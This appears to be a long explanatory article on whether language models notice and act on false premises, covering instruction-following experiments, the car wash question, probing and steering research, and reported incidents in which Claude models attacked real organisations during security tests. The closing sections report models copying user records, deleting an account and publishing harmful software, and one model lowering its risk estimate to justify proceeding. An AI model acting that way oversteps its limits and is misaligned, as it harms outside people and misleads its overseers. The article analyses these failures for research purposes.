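In another experiment, Camassa and Shiller asked the models, just before the last question, to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, mainly because most models predicted the pattern and then continued it. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction in 93% of trials but predicted in only 14% that it would, so its answer usually differed from its prediction. Making a prediction lowered the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction from 41% to 14%, and raised GPT-5.2's rate from 10% to 33%.

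People can also get stuck in a pattern that no longer suits the task. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins had people measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, one gets 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice. After several problems that needed this method, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and had to measure out 20. Most used the old method, which still works, although 23 − 3 is much simpler. They still got the right amount, whereas a model that writes "EU" gets the task wrong.

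### Varied answers

Models resisted the pattern longer on tasks than on fixed answers. This may be because a task makes the model use the question, since it can't translate a sentence without processing it. Another possible reason is that a task produces a different answer each time, so there is no single word to repeat.

Camassa and Shiller separated the two with new conditions. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while the inserted answers always said "economics". This task requires using the question but allows only a one-word answer. In the others, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a set topic, animals or geography, while the inserted answers covered the other topic.

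| Condition | Uses the question | Varied sentences | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" every time | no | no | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | yes | no | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences on a set topic | no | yes | 41% | 87% | 62% |
| The eight tasks | yes | yes | 38% | 57% | 70% |

In Gemma and GPT-5.2, using the question helped only a little, while varied sentences helped a lot. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety, not engagement with the content, predicts whether a model keeps to its instruction. They suggest that attention heads, the network components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, may explain this. Some heads find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and make whatever came next there more likely. Such heads can find a match much more easily in fifty identical answers than in fifty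 different paragraphs about geography.

The result holds in two of the three models; Llama 3.3 did worse with varied sentences than with one-word answers. The varied sentences were also longer, so telling whether length or variety matters would require a condition with long but identical answers.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that Gemma and GPT-5.2 were only judging what the user wanted. Eight answers about the wrong topic are about as good evidence that an instruction no longer applies as eight answers with the wrong word. If the models had been using the answers only as evidence of what the user wanted, the form of the answers should have mattered much less.

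### An unsuitable kind of reasoning

A model can also ignore an instruction because it doesn't suit the problem. Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance versus Sensibility*, gave models problems that call for one of three kinds of reasoning:

- Deduction applies a general rule to a case, as in a logic puzzle.
- Induction infers a rule from examples, as when one continues a series of numbers.
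- Abduction looks for the best explanation, such as what must have happened in the middle of a story.

Each prompt told the model which kind of reasoning to use, whether or not it suited the problem. Another language model then classified the reasoning in the response, and its labels agreed well with human labels.

In 43.5% of all responses, the models went against the instruction and used the suitable kind of reasoning. In 18.6%, they followed the instruction and used an unsuitable kind. Both percentages are out of all responses, including those where the instruction was suitable. If every problem came equally often with each of the three instructions, two thirds of the instructions were unsuitable. Given an unsuitable instruction, the models would then have used the suitable kind about 65% of the time and followed the instruction about 28% of the time.

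GPT-5.1 reasoned suitably most often, in 88.1% of its responses. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 58.2% and was the most obedient model. Suitable reasoning also led to more right answers, especially on logic puzzles, where it was 20 to 40 points more accurate than obedient but unsuitable reasoning.

Sometimes the model followed the instruction only in its wording. Tan and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to use abduction to decide whether Missoula is in Montana, given a premise that lists Missoula among Montana's cities. The model wrote that it was looking for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis" but then took the answer directly from the premise, which is deduction.

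These results could mean that models assess whether an instruction fits the problem, or only that they reason in the usual way for each kind of problem. A series of numbers nearly always comes with a search for the rule behind it, so a model that follows this habit will reason suitably whether or not it assesses the instruction. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, the pattern competing with the instruction was in the conversation, whereas here it could come from training and happens to suit the problem. Distinguishing habit from assessment requires problems on which the usual response is wrong.

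### Likely answers and right answers

The best-known early study of such problems is *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). It argues that because models learn by predicting text, they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One of its tests uses a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Although the decoding rule is the same for every sentence, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

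Leaning towards likely sentences can be reasonable. People often do it when they read bad handwriting, and a model that decodes individual letters unreliably would make fewer mistakes that way. But the cipher determines every letter, so a system that applied the rule reliably would not need to guess.

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did better when the answer was likely text, and it needed fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. Both models are now old, but the studies matter because the researchers predicted a particular kind of error from the training objective and then found it, and because they showed that written reasoning reduced the effect without removing it.

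Training on narrower data can leave an instruction with almost no effect on a model's output. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built Centaur by further training a Llama model on about 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, to predict what a participant will choose next. Wei Liu and Nai Ding argue in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* that Centaur doesn't understand the tasks. When they replaced a task's description with an instruction to give one fixed response, Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made in the original experiment.

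This is a serious problem for Centaur as a model of how people think, because a person who read the new instruction would behave differently. Centaur's training makes the result less surprising. Participants in the original transcripts followed the experiment's instructions, so Centaur could often predict their next choice from the earlier ones. The result doesn't apply to assistant models, which are trained to follow instructions.

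### Walking to the car wash

In the car wash question, the familiar answer conflicts with what the task requires, and the example needs no cipher or special training. The answer to whether to walk or drive a short distance is usually "walk", but here the car has to be at the car wash.

In February 2026, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the AI company Opper (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 42 chose "walk". Over ten runs, 33 models were wrong every time and five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4.

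The reasons are more informative than the score. Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive" in the first run, but on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still answered "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. A reader with a situation model of the errand would notice that the car was still at home.

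Of 10,000 people who got the same question with the same two buttons, 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but his table shows that it beats 46, since seven models were right at least eight times out of ten. Some people were surely clicking without reading. But half of all random clicks would land on "drive", so random clicking could explain all the errors only if 57% of the participants did it. It seems more likely that many people read the question and, like some models, answered based on the short distance.

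In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says he thinks the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off. That fits Grok, whose reasoning versions did far better than the one without, but not Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model that was right every time, or Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that was right twice in ten tries. His colleague Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works as a test because models have since learned the example from the internet. If she is right, a newer model's correct answer to it is weak evidence that the model considered where the car was.

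### Taking away the reason to drive

A correct answer can also mislead because a model that always recommended driving would be right whenever the car needed washing. Li and colleagues, whose car wash study supplied the measure of behavioural assessment used earlier, therefore compared questions with and without the hidden condition.

They began by varying the distance. For each of seven open models, they computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

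s(distance) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. When the goal is a coffee shop, the score should be high for short distances and fall as the distance grows. When the goal is a car wash, it should be negative at every distance, because nobody can wash a car at home by walking away from it. In fact, the car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee shop curve in every model, only lower:

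s(distance to car wash) ≈ s(distance to coffee shop) + shift

The shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. In six of the seven models, it was too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance, so they recommended walking to a nearby car wash. They switched to driving at a distance that varied by model from 200 metres to 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving throughout, mostly because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9, so an average shift of −2.5 brought it to about −1.6.

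The shift shows that the goal affects the answer. That effect may not come from where the car has to be, because the car wash question also contains the word "car", which could make "drive" more likely by association.

To address this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 everyday scenarios for the second part of the study, each in two versions that usually differ by a word or two. In one scenario, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. The researchers kept only pairs for which human raters agreed that the change reverses the right choice, and used them to test models available in July 2026. The table shows how often each model chose the option that the hidden condition would require, such as driving.

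| Respondent | Condition applies | Condition removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

By this measure, the better models assess such conditions nearly as well as the raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matches them. The raters' score is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. The models' more common mistake was now to choose the cautious option when nothing required it, which is the opposite of the original mistake.

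Models still make the original mistake in one kind of scenario, where an object has to be at the destination. Across the ten models tested, 73% of choices in these scenarios were correct, compared with 92% or more for other hidden conditions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Danilevsky's remark may explain some of this, because a model can learn the answer about the car wash without learning anything that helps with tyres.

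Prompts that help with the car wash question also look less impressive when one takes the condition away. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the bare question correctly, but did so 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation, task, action and result in order. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 100% with this method and mentioned in every response that the car had to be there. The success rate fell to between 0% and 30% when the method was part of a longer prompt like those companies use in products.

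Li and colleagues tested four models with three related prompts, one of which asks for a list of the conditions the goal depends on. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model made a model reliably better at telling the two versions apart, and the gain was small. Listing the conditions didn't change GPT-5.4's success on the original versions, but it led the model to apply the condition more often in versions where it was missing.

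### Noticing the problem and going ahead

Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the automatic wash but still chose to walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make this kind of mistake. Each of its 1,145 tasks describes something impossible, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. A response counts as correct only if it identifies the problem and doesn't go on to give a plan or result.

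Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the tasks until a strong model failed on them, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing kinds of failure. GLM-5.1 identified the problem and declined in 27% of cases, but identified it and complied in 44%. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and complied in only 13.5% of cases, and most of its failures were responses that never mentioned the problem.

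Models gave fewer correct responses on tasks that contained more numbers. For tasks where models had noticed the problem and complied, Wu and colleagues asked separately about the relevant facts, and the models could often supply them. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the task suppresses it. The first claim is well supported. But a model that can say what a slotted spoon does when asked may never have used that knowledge while calculating how many trips the water would take, and its answers to a separate question can't show whether it did.

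## Whether an internal state tracks the premise and drives the answer

Researchers have to examine the network during the task to find out whether a model uses what it knows about slotted spoons while it plans to carry water in one. They can use a probe to read a property from the network's activations, or they can intervene by changing the activations and observing what happens to the output. Showing that a model assesses a premise in the functional sense requires both kinds of evidence.

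### Reading a state and changing it

To train a probe on the library problem, researchers would run the model on several hundred sound and flawed versions and save the activations at one point in the network, such as after the question's last token. Each version then becomes a list of numbers, h, with a label. A program looks for weights w and a constant b that bring

P(flawed | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

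close to 1 for the flawed versions and close to 0 for the sound ones. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The researchers then try the probe on versions they held back. The language model doesn't change during any of this, and it never receives the probe's verdict.

A probe can therefore succeed even if the state it reads has no effect on the answer. Suppose one activation is 1 when the two percentages conflict and 0 otherwise, but every later layer multiplies it by zero. A probe that reads this activation will always be right, but removing the activation would not change the model's answers.

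The most common intervention, called steering, adds a chosen direction v to the activations:

new h = h + α·v

The number α sets the strength of the push. Researchers can also delete a direction or copy in activations from a run on a different question. If any of these changes makes the model start or stop objecting to the premise, the changed activations can affect whether it objects.

An intervention isn't enough by itself either. Some directions make a model more likely to begin its reply with "Unfortunately", and pushing the activations along one of them would produce objections to sound and flawed problems alike. Without the intervention, the activations along that direction might be the same for both kinds of problem.

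### Questions that a passage can't answer

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three models passages paired with questions, not all of which the passages answered. As with the captain's age, the false premise is that the text contains enough information to answer the question. They trained probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the activations for the first token of the reply. The table shows results for Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a high score requires flagging most of the unanswerable questions with few false alarms.

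| Question collection | Model's replies, plain prompt | Model's replies, with a hint | Probe, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |

The hint told the model what to write if a question had no answer. It greatly improved the replies but hardly changed the probe's scores. Premise Critique Bench left it unclear whether models compare a problem's conditions only when told to look for a flaw. In these older models, at least, the relevant information was in the activations with or without the hint, and the hint affected whether the reply reflected it.

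However, the probe may have relied on how loosely the question and paragraph fit together. To create unanswerable examples from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, Slobodkin and colleagues paired each question with a similar paragraph that annotators had not marked as the one containing the answer. In SQuAD, by contrast, people wrote the unanswerable questions by hand to go with the passage. Probes trained on one collection still worked on the others, though less well, which a cue specific to one collection can't explain.

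Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether Flan-UL2 used the information in its activations about whether a question is answerable. As the model produced its first token, they made the smallest change to its activations that stops any linear probe from recovering that information. On SQuAD, the model's score for recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact answers to answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change did some general damage. But the larger drop in the first score suggests that the model was using some of the information the probe recovered.

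A successor, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), adds each candidate direction to the model's activations in turn and keeps the one that most raises the probability of "un", the start of the word "unanswerable". This guarantees that the chosen direction affects the output, but it could also favour a direction that merely promotes that word. The direction must still separate answerable from unanswerable questions when it is not being added to the activations.

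The effect of a push can also depend on the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about videos, using the average difference in activations between unanswerable questions and matched answerable ones as the direction. Pushing Qwen3-VL-8B towards abstention raised the share of answerable questions it declined from 0% to 1% under a standard prompt, and from 11% to 54% under a guided prompt. Someone who had tested only the standard prompt might have concluded that the state had no influence. Directions from ill-posed questions about intact videos also controlled abstention when the problem was in the video, and directions from flawed videos controlled abstention on ill-posed questions, so this state isn't tied to one kind of defect.

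Contradictory maths problems are closer to the library case. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trains separate probes for whether a maths problem is solvable and whether the model states its verdict, then steers the model along the probes' directions. Separate probes matter in cases like the yarn problem, where DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly returned to a conflict in its reasoning but left it out of its reply. A single probe trained on replies would have missed the conflict or failed to separate it from the decision to mention it.

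### A basketball player who doesn't exist

The question "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" assumes that this player exists. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal states that respond to names like this one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction, called a feature or latent, usually has a strength of zero.

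They asked Google's Gemma 2 about players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for features that were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, across all four subjects. The best unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and the best known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

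Their results suggest the following route for the question about Wilson Brown:

1. In the early layers, attention heads gather the name into the activations at its last token, "Brown".
2. By the middle layers, the unknown-name feature is active at that token.
3. Later heads, which for a known player would fetch facts such as a birth date and carry them to the end of the prompt, pay less attention to the name.
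4. The chat version of Gemma declines to answer.

When Ferrando and colleagues increased the known-name feature instead, the model invented an answer about Brown. Increasing the unknown-name feature made Gemma's smallest version decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, far more than increasing random features did. It could also make the model decline to answer a question about a famous player. Removing the unknown-name feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced how often it declined.

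Ferrando and colleagues found the features with an autoencoder trained on the base model, yet the features affected the chat model's refusals. Further training had apparently connected refusal to a state the base model already had. This fits Sutskever's view that later training mostly teaches a model how to behave, although the evidence covers only names.

Declining to answer seems to be the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features is active when the Assistant questions a premise or lacks information, and it is also active, to some degree, for almost any user's prompt. Features for familiar names and topics suppress this group. If someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the group stays active because the name is unfamiliar, and the model's reply is an apology that it has no record of him. Michael Jordan's name suppresses the group, and the model answers "Basketball". Switching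 on the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin makes the model name a sport, sometimes chess.

However, a model may recognize a name but lack the information to answer a question about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, and the model declined to answer when researchers reduced their activation enough.

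These features also don't track whether a premise is true. A real but obscure player could activate the unknown-name feature as easily as Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist. The question about the linguist who invented the lightbulb may contain no unfamiliar names, so a model could recognize everything in it and still have no signal that its premise is false.

### Natural values and strong pushes

The pushes in these experiments were large. Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice the overall size of the model's activations, and the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku had to set features well above their ordinary values. A push that large may affect the output by a route the model doesn't normally use, in which case the result shows little about how the model ordinarily produces its answers.

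Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the test on Gemma with values that occur naturally. They matched questions about known and unknown names. In what they call installation, they copy a feature's value from the question about the unknown name into the question about the known one, and see how much more often the model abstains. Their definition of abstaining includes rejecting the premise. They measure the result as a fraction of the natural difference:

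installation strength = rise in abstention after copying / natural difference in abstention

Suppose the model abstains on 70% of questions about unknown names and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the feature's value raises the 10% to 16%, the feature would account for 6 of the 60 percentage points of difference, a strength of 0.1.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect, but installing natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference. A model answers less accurately when a question uses a rare alias instead of a common name for the same thing, and installing the known-name feature's common-name value into the alias question didn't recover the lost accuracy. The method can find effects at natural values, since it did so for a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions.

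The autoencoder might have split a real state into misleading pieces, so Che and Li also tested the plain average difference between activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the unknown-name value had a strong effect, but removing it by copying the known-name value into a question about an unknown name had a weak effect. In Gemma, removal had the stronger effect and installation had a weak one.

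Removing the direction corresponds to the overwriting test suggested earlier for the library problem. It shows that Gemma's abstention depends partly on the direction, though the direction can't produce much abstention alone. Llama's direction can produce abstention, but there is little evidence that the model normally relies on it. Restoring the direction after damage earlier in the network brought back little of the behaviour. It should have brought back much more if other parts of Llama carried the same information and made up for the direction's removal.

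### When the model knows the right answer

Testing false premises about familiar things requires a different experiment. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) selected facts that Llama 2 chat models stated correctly when asked directly. They then altered these facts and built questions on them, such as one asking why Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1920 (he received the 1921 prize). For films, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct fact every time when asked directly, but in only 24.3% of its answers to the false-premise questions.

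To locate the cause, they added a sentence after each question for the model to complete with the true fact. They ran the model on the original question, and again with the false detail replaced by a placeholder such as "XX". In a third run, they used the original question but gave one attention head its output from the placeholder run, while keeping all the other heads as they had been. The head's influence is

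influence = P(true fact) with the replacement − P(true fact) without it

A few heads, mostly in the earlier layers, had far more influence than the rest. Yuan and colleagues call them false premise heads. When they set the output of these heads to zero at the tokens of the false detail, more answers contained the true fact:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Heads switched off at the false detail |
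|---|---|---|
| 7B, films | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| 7B, prizes | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| 13B, films | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| 13B, prizes | 4.8% | 24.3% |

In the 7B model, switching off just five heads was enough. Switching off randomly chosen heads made no difference on the film questions (46.2%). Switching off heads located with the prize questions worked about as well on the film questions as switching off heads located with the film questions themselves.

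This is good evidence about what drives the wrong answers, but it doesn't show that anything in the model tracks whether the premise is true. The two heads that Yuan and colleagues examine more closely mostly attend to nearby tokens, and they might do the same with a true date. The researchers also had to know which tokens were false to switch the heads off at those tokens. They count an answer as correct if it contains the true fact, even if it doesn't point out the mistake.

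False statements in the context may influence a model by adding to its internal state without removing information about the true answer. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) measured how contexts that contradict known facts change the activations of three models. These contexts added a component nearly at right angles to the direction of the true answer, and the overall size of the activations stayed stable in two of the models.

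Say a model's internal state has a component of size 1 along the true answer, and the context adds a component of size 2 at right angles to it. The state then points about 63° away from the true answer, although the component along the true answer is still 1. The model can therefore give a different answer without having lost the fact. Zhang and Lin conclude that models only simulate adopting the false claim. The geometry is compatible with this, but it would look the same if a model had weighed the source and reasonably deferred to it.

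### Accurate probes that point in different directions

The probes that Herrmann and Levinstein criticized failed on sentences with "not" added. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes transferred between collections. This result and the video directions in *TRAPSBench* partly answer the criticism, because a probe tied to one set of sentences shouldn't transfer. They don't show that the probes detect truth, since a probe that detects a broader cue, such as how unusual a question is, would also transfer.

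Another difficulty is that several probes can detect the same thing along quite different directions in a model's internal state. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions, one in the developer's system message and one from the user. For instance, the system message might demand JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain prose. They trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. In three models, the best probes were right 93% to 97% of the time on samples with equal numbers of each outcome.

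Some of this accuracy requires no access to the network. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompt worded them reached 80%, compared with 97% for the best probe. The probe's accuracy fell to about 50% when the labels were shuffled, so it wasn't just fitting noise.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three methods to find their directions. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosines for the three pairs of methods were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. The researchers describe the probes as equivalent classifiers, though the best accuracies in Llama ranged from 81% to 97%.

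A simple example shows how this can happen. Let y be 1 if the model will follow the system message and 0 if it won't, and let n be noise that also reaches a second activation:

A = y + n

B = n/10

The averages of the two groups differ only in A, so the average-difference method gives the direction (1, 0). But A − 10B equals y exactly, so the most accurate probe uses the direction (1, −10), which has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the first. If the rest of the network uses only A, steering along the more accurate direction mostly changes B, which has no effect on the answer, so the best direction for reading a state can be a poor one for changing it.

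The intervention test in Llama 3.1 8B, which used four of the conflicts, gave a similar result. Without steering, the model followed the system message in 13.2% of its intelligible responses. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%, and it also caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four directions, each from a probe trained on a single conflict, raised the rate to 53.0%, although none of the four had much effect alone.

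The 53.0% figure is probably somewhat too high. When the system message required the present tense and the user wanted the past, one steered response used the future, telling a person on a tight budget that they would "not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The grader counted this as following the system message because it found no past tense. Steering had almost no effect on two of the eight combinations of conflict and assignment.

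So an average of probe directions can influence which instruction Llama follows, but a single probe's accuracy doesn't show whether its direction can. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes trained on one category of conflict, such as formatting, did no better than chance on average when tested on other categories. Even a perfect probe here would predict what the model is about to do without showing that the model had recognized the two instructions as incompatible.

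*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds a similar gap for a model's ignorance of facts. Probes transferred from one model to another achieved 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred steering directions had only 30% to 79% of the effect on abstention for uncertain errors that the receiving model's own direction had.

One reply is that finding different directions doesn't disprove an underlying state. In the example above, both directions depend on the same y. Similarly, a thermometer and the frost on a window both indicate a room's temperature, but scraping off the frost won't warm the room. A failed intervention may therefore show that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. But anyone who claims that the state drives the answer still has to find the right thing and change it.

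### Results for each kind of premise

| Kind of premise | Readable state | Evidence that it drives the response | Functional sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Yes for unfamiliar names; unclear for false claims about familiar things | Strong steering effects, mixed results at natural values | Partly shown |
| Consistency | Yes for missing information | Erasure reduced recognition of unanswerable questions in one model | Partly shown |
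| Unstated means | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Situational | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

For factual premises, the evidence is strongest when the question contains a name the model doesn't recognize. Gemma has an internal state that varies with whether it recognizes the name, and its abstention depends partly on that state within the range of values that occur naturally. In the linguist and lightbulb example, Yuan and colleagues identified a cause of errors, but not a state that tracks the falsehood. To connect such a state to the errors, one could look for a state that differs between "linguist" and "inventor" in the question and then swap its value.

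The verdict on consistency is based mainly on questions that a passage can't answer. These questions lack information but don't necessarily contain a contradiction. Running a probe and the overwriting test on the four versions of the library problem would test consistency more directly.

None of these studies tests for an internal state that represents the need to have the car at the car wash. The paired scenarios in Li and colleagues' car wash study would suit such a test because replacing a couch with a lamp changes what the goal requires but little of the wording. If inserting an activation from the couch version into the lamp version made the model recommend driving, and inserting it into prompts about unrelated choices between walking and driving had no effect, that would be evidence that the model assesses the premise in the functional sense.

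Testing for situational premises would require activations from a longer task, such as the security exercise, because the evidence appears during the work. Researchers would need pairs of runs with identical instructions, one in which a file arrives from an outside address and one in which a similar file arrives from inside the test system. Otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting differences in the instructions rather than the evidence.

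## False premises about the model's own situation

Sometimes the false premise comes from the model itself. *The model won't question your premise* (Leth, 2026) describes building a food diary app with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The app is meant to identify which food is causing a person's symptoms. Leth tested it on invented diaries in which one food caused the symptoms, and measured how often the app identified that food and how often it wrongly picked another.

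Over six rounds, Leth and the agent changed one thing at a time and got clear numbers back. In every round, the culprit made the imaginary person ill about half the times they ate it. The model, not Leth, had set that rate, and it carried over to later sessions because it was already in the code. But someone who gets ill that often has little need for an app to find out why. When Leth lowered the rate to something more realistic, the app went from looking dependable to looking close to useless.

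An agent with tools can collect new evidence, so assessing a premise includes deciding whether to do so. Claude Code, for example, could have rerun the test at a lower rate. This ability also gives an agent some of the contact with the world that Shanahan thinks belief requires.

Leth concludes that the model won't question a premise, but his story doesn't show that people are better at it. Like the model, he accepted the rate for six rounds. Elsewhere in the project, work on a suspected problem went on for weeks before anyone took measurements, which showed that the problem didn't exist at the sizes that mattered.

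### When a check is worth its cost

An agent can't check everything, so it needs some way to choose. Suppose it is 95% sure that its environment is a harmless test, and that acting on a mistake would cost 100 times as much as checking. Going ahead without a check has an expected cost of

0.05 × 100 = 5

and the check costs 1. The agent should check, even though it is probably right. It could reasonably skip the check only if it were more than 99% sure.

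This assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If the check would identify a real system only a fraction q of the time, it saves 5 × q on average and is worth doing when q is above 0.2.

### What the models had been told

In 2026, AI companies discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during security tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI did so in tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentionally available in a few cases.

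Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents involving its own models, covering seven runs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also agreed to investigate the incidents. The findings below are Anthropic's own, and it relied heavily on language models to classify what its models wrote.

In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have internet access. The instructions didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

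| Model | Signs that the targets were real | What it wrote about them | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A live website with hundreds of users | The site was real but part of the exercise | Copied user records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Protection against automated sign-ups, working payment pages, outside security scanners | Nearly always that they were simulated | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems ran |
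| Internal research model | Genuine security certificates and, later, a real company's name | They belonged to a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognized the company | Broke into outside systems, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that seemed unrelated to the exercise | Nearly always that they belonged to the exercise | Changed a system's settings and read someone's personal information |

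The details for Opus 4.7 come from the most aggressive of its four runs. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. Anthropic hasn't yet investigated that incident in the same depth, so it is unclear how the model would have interpreted the same signs in another context.

In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said the models attacked real systems because they had been misinformed and believed those systems were part of the simulation. In the later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation for Mythos 5 and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

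### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic took each result that Mythos 5's tools had returned during the incident, showed it to separate copies of the model without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies labelled 79% of the results as real. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly described the results as real for only 1% of its actions, described them as simulated for 72%, and didn't raise the question for 27%.

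The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The copies were answering a direct question, and nobody had told them that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts that statement should need more evidence to reject it. Builders of security tests also include realistic details on purpose, according to the first report.

Even so, a reader should combine the evidence. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate that the internet is real, then meets five independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together, the signs should raise that estimate to about 63%. A reader who dismisses each sign separately, because a simulation could have included it, will stay at 5%.

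Trust in the instruction also can't explain when the model's answers changed. Anthropic's researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when the model published the harmful software, around action 1,400. By then the model had seen more evidence that the internet was real. Its answers apparently depended on how much text in its context already treated the internet as fake.

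At action 81, the researchers asked for the probability that the target was real, and Mythos 5 gave 5%. They pointed out that it had earlier stated it wouldn't take this step if the target were real, and asked why it was going ahead. It then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. The question gave the model a reason to stop but no new information about the target. This is a clear failure in the reason-giving sense, because the model changed its estimate instead of its plan.

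Under the cost calculation, both 5% and 2% were enough to justify a check, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

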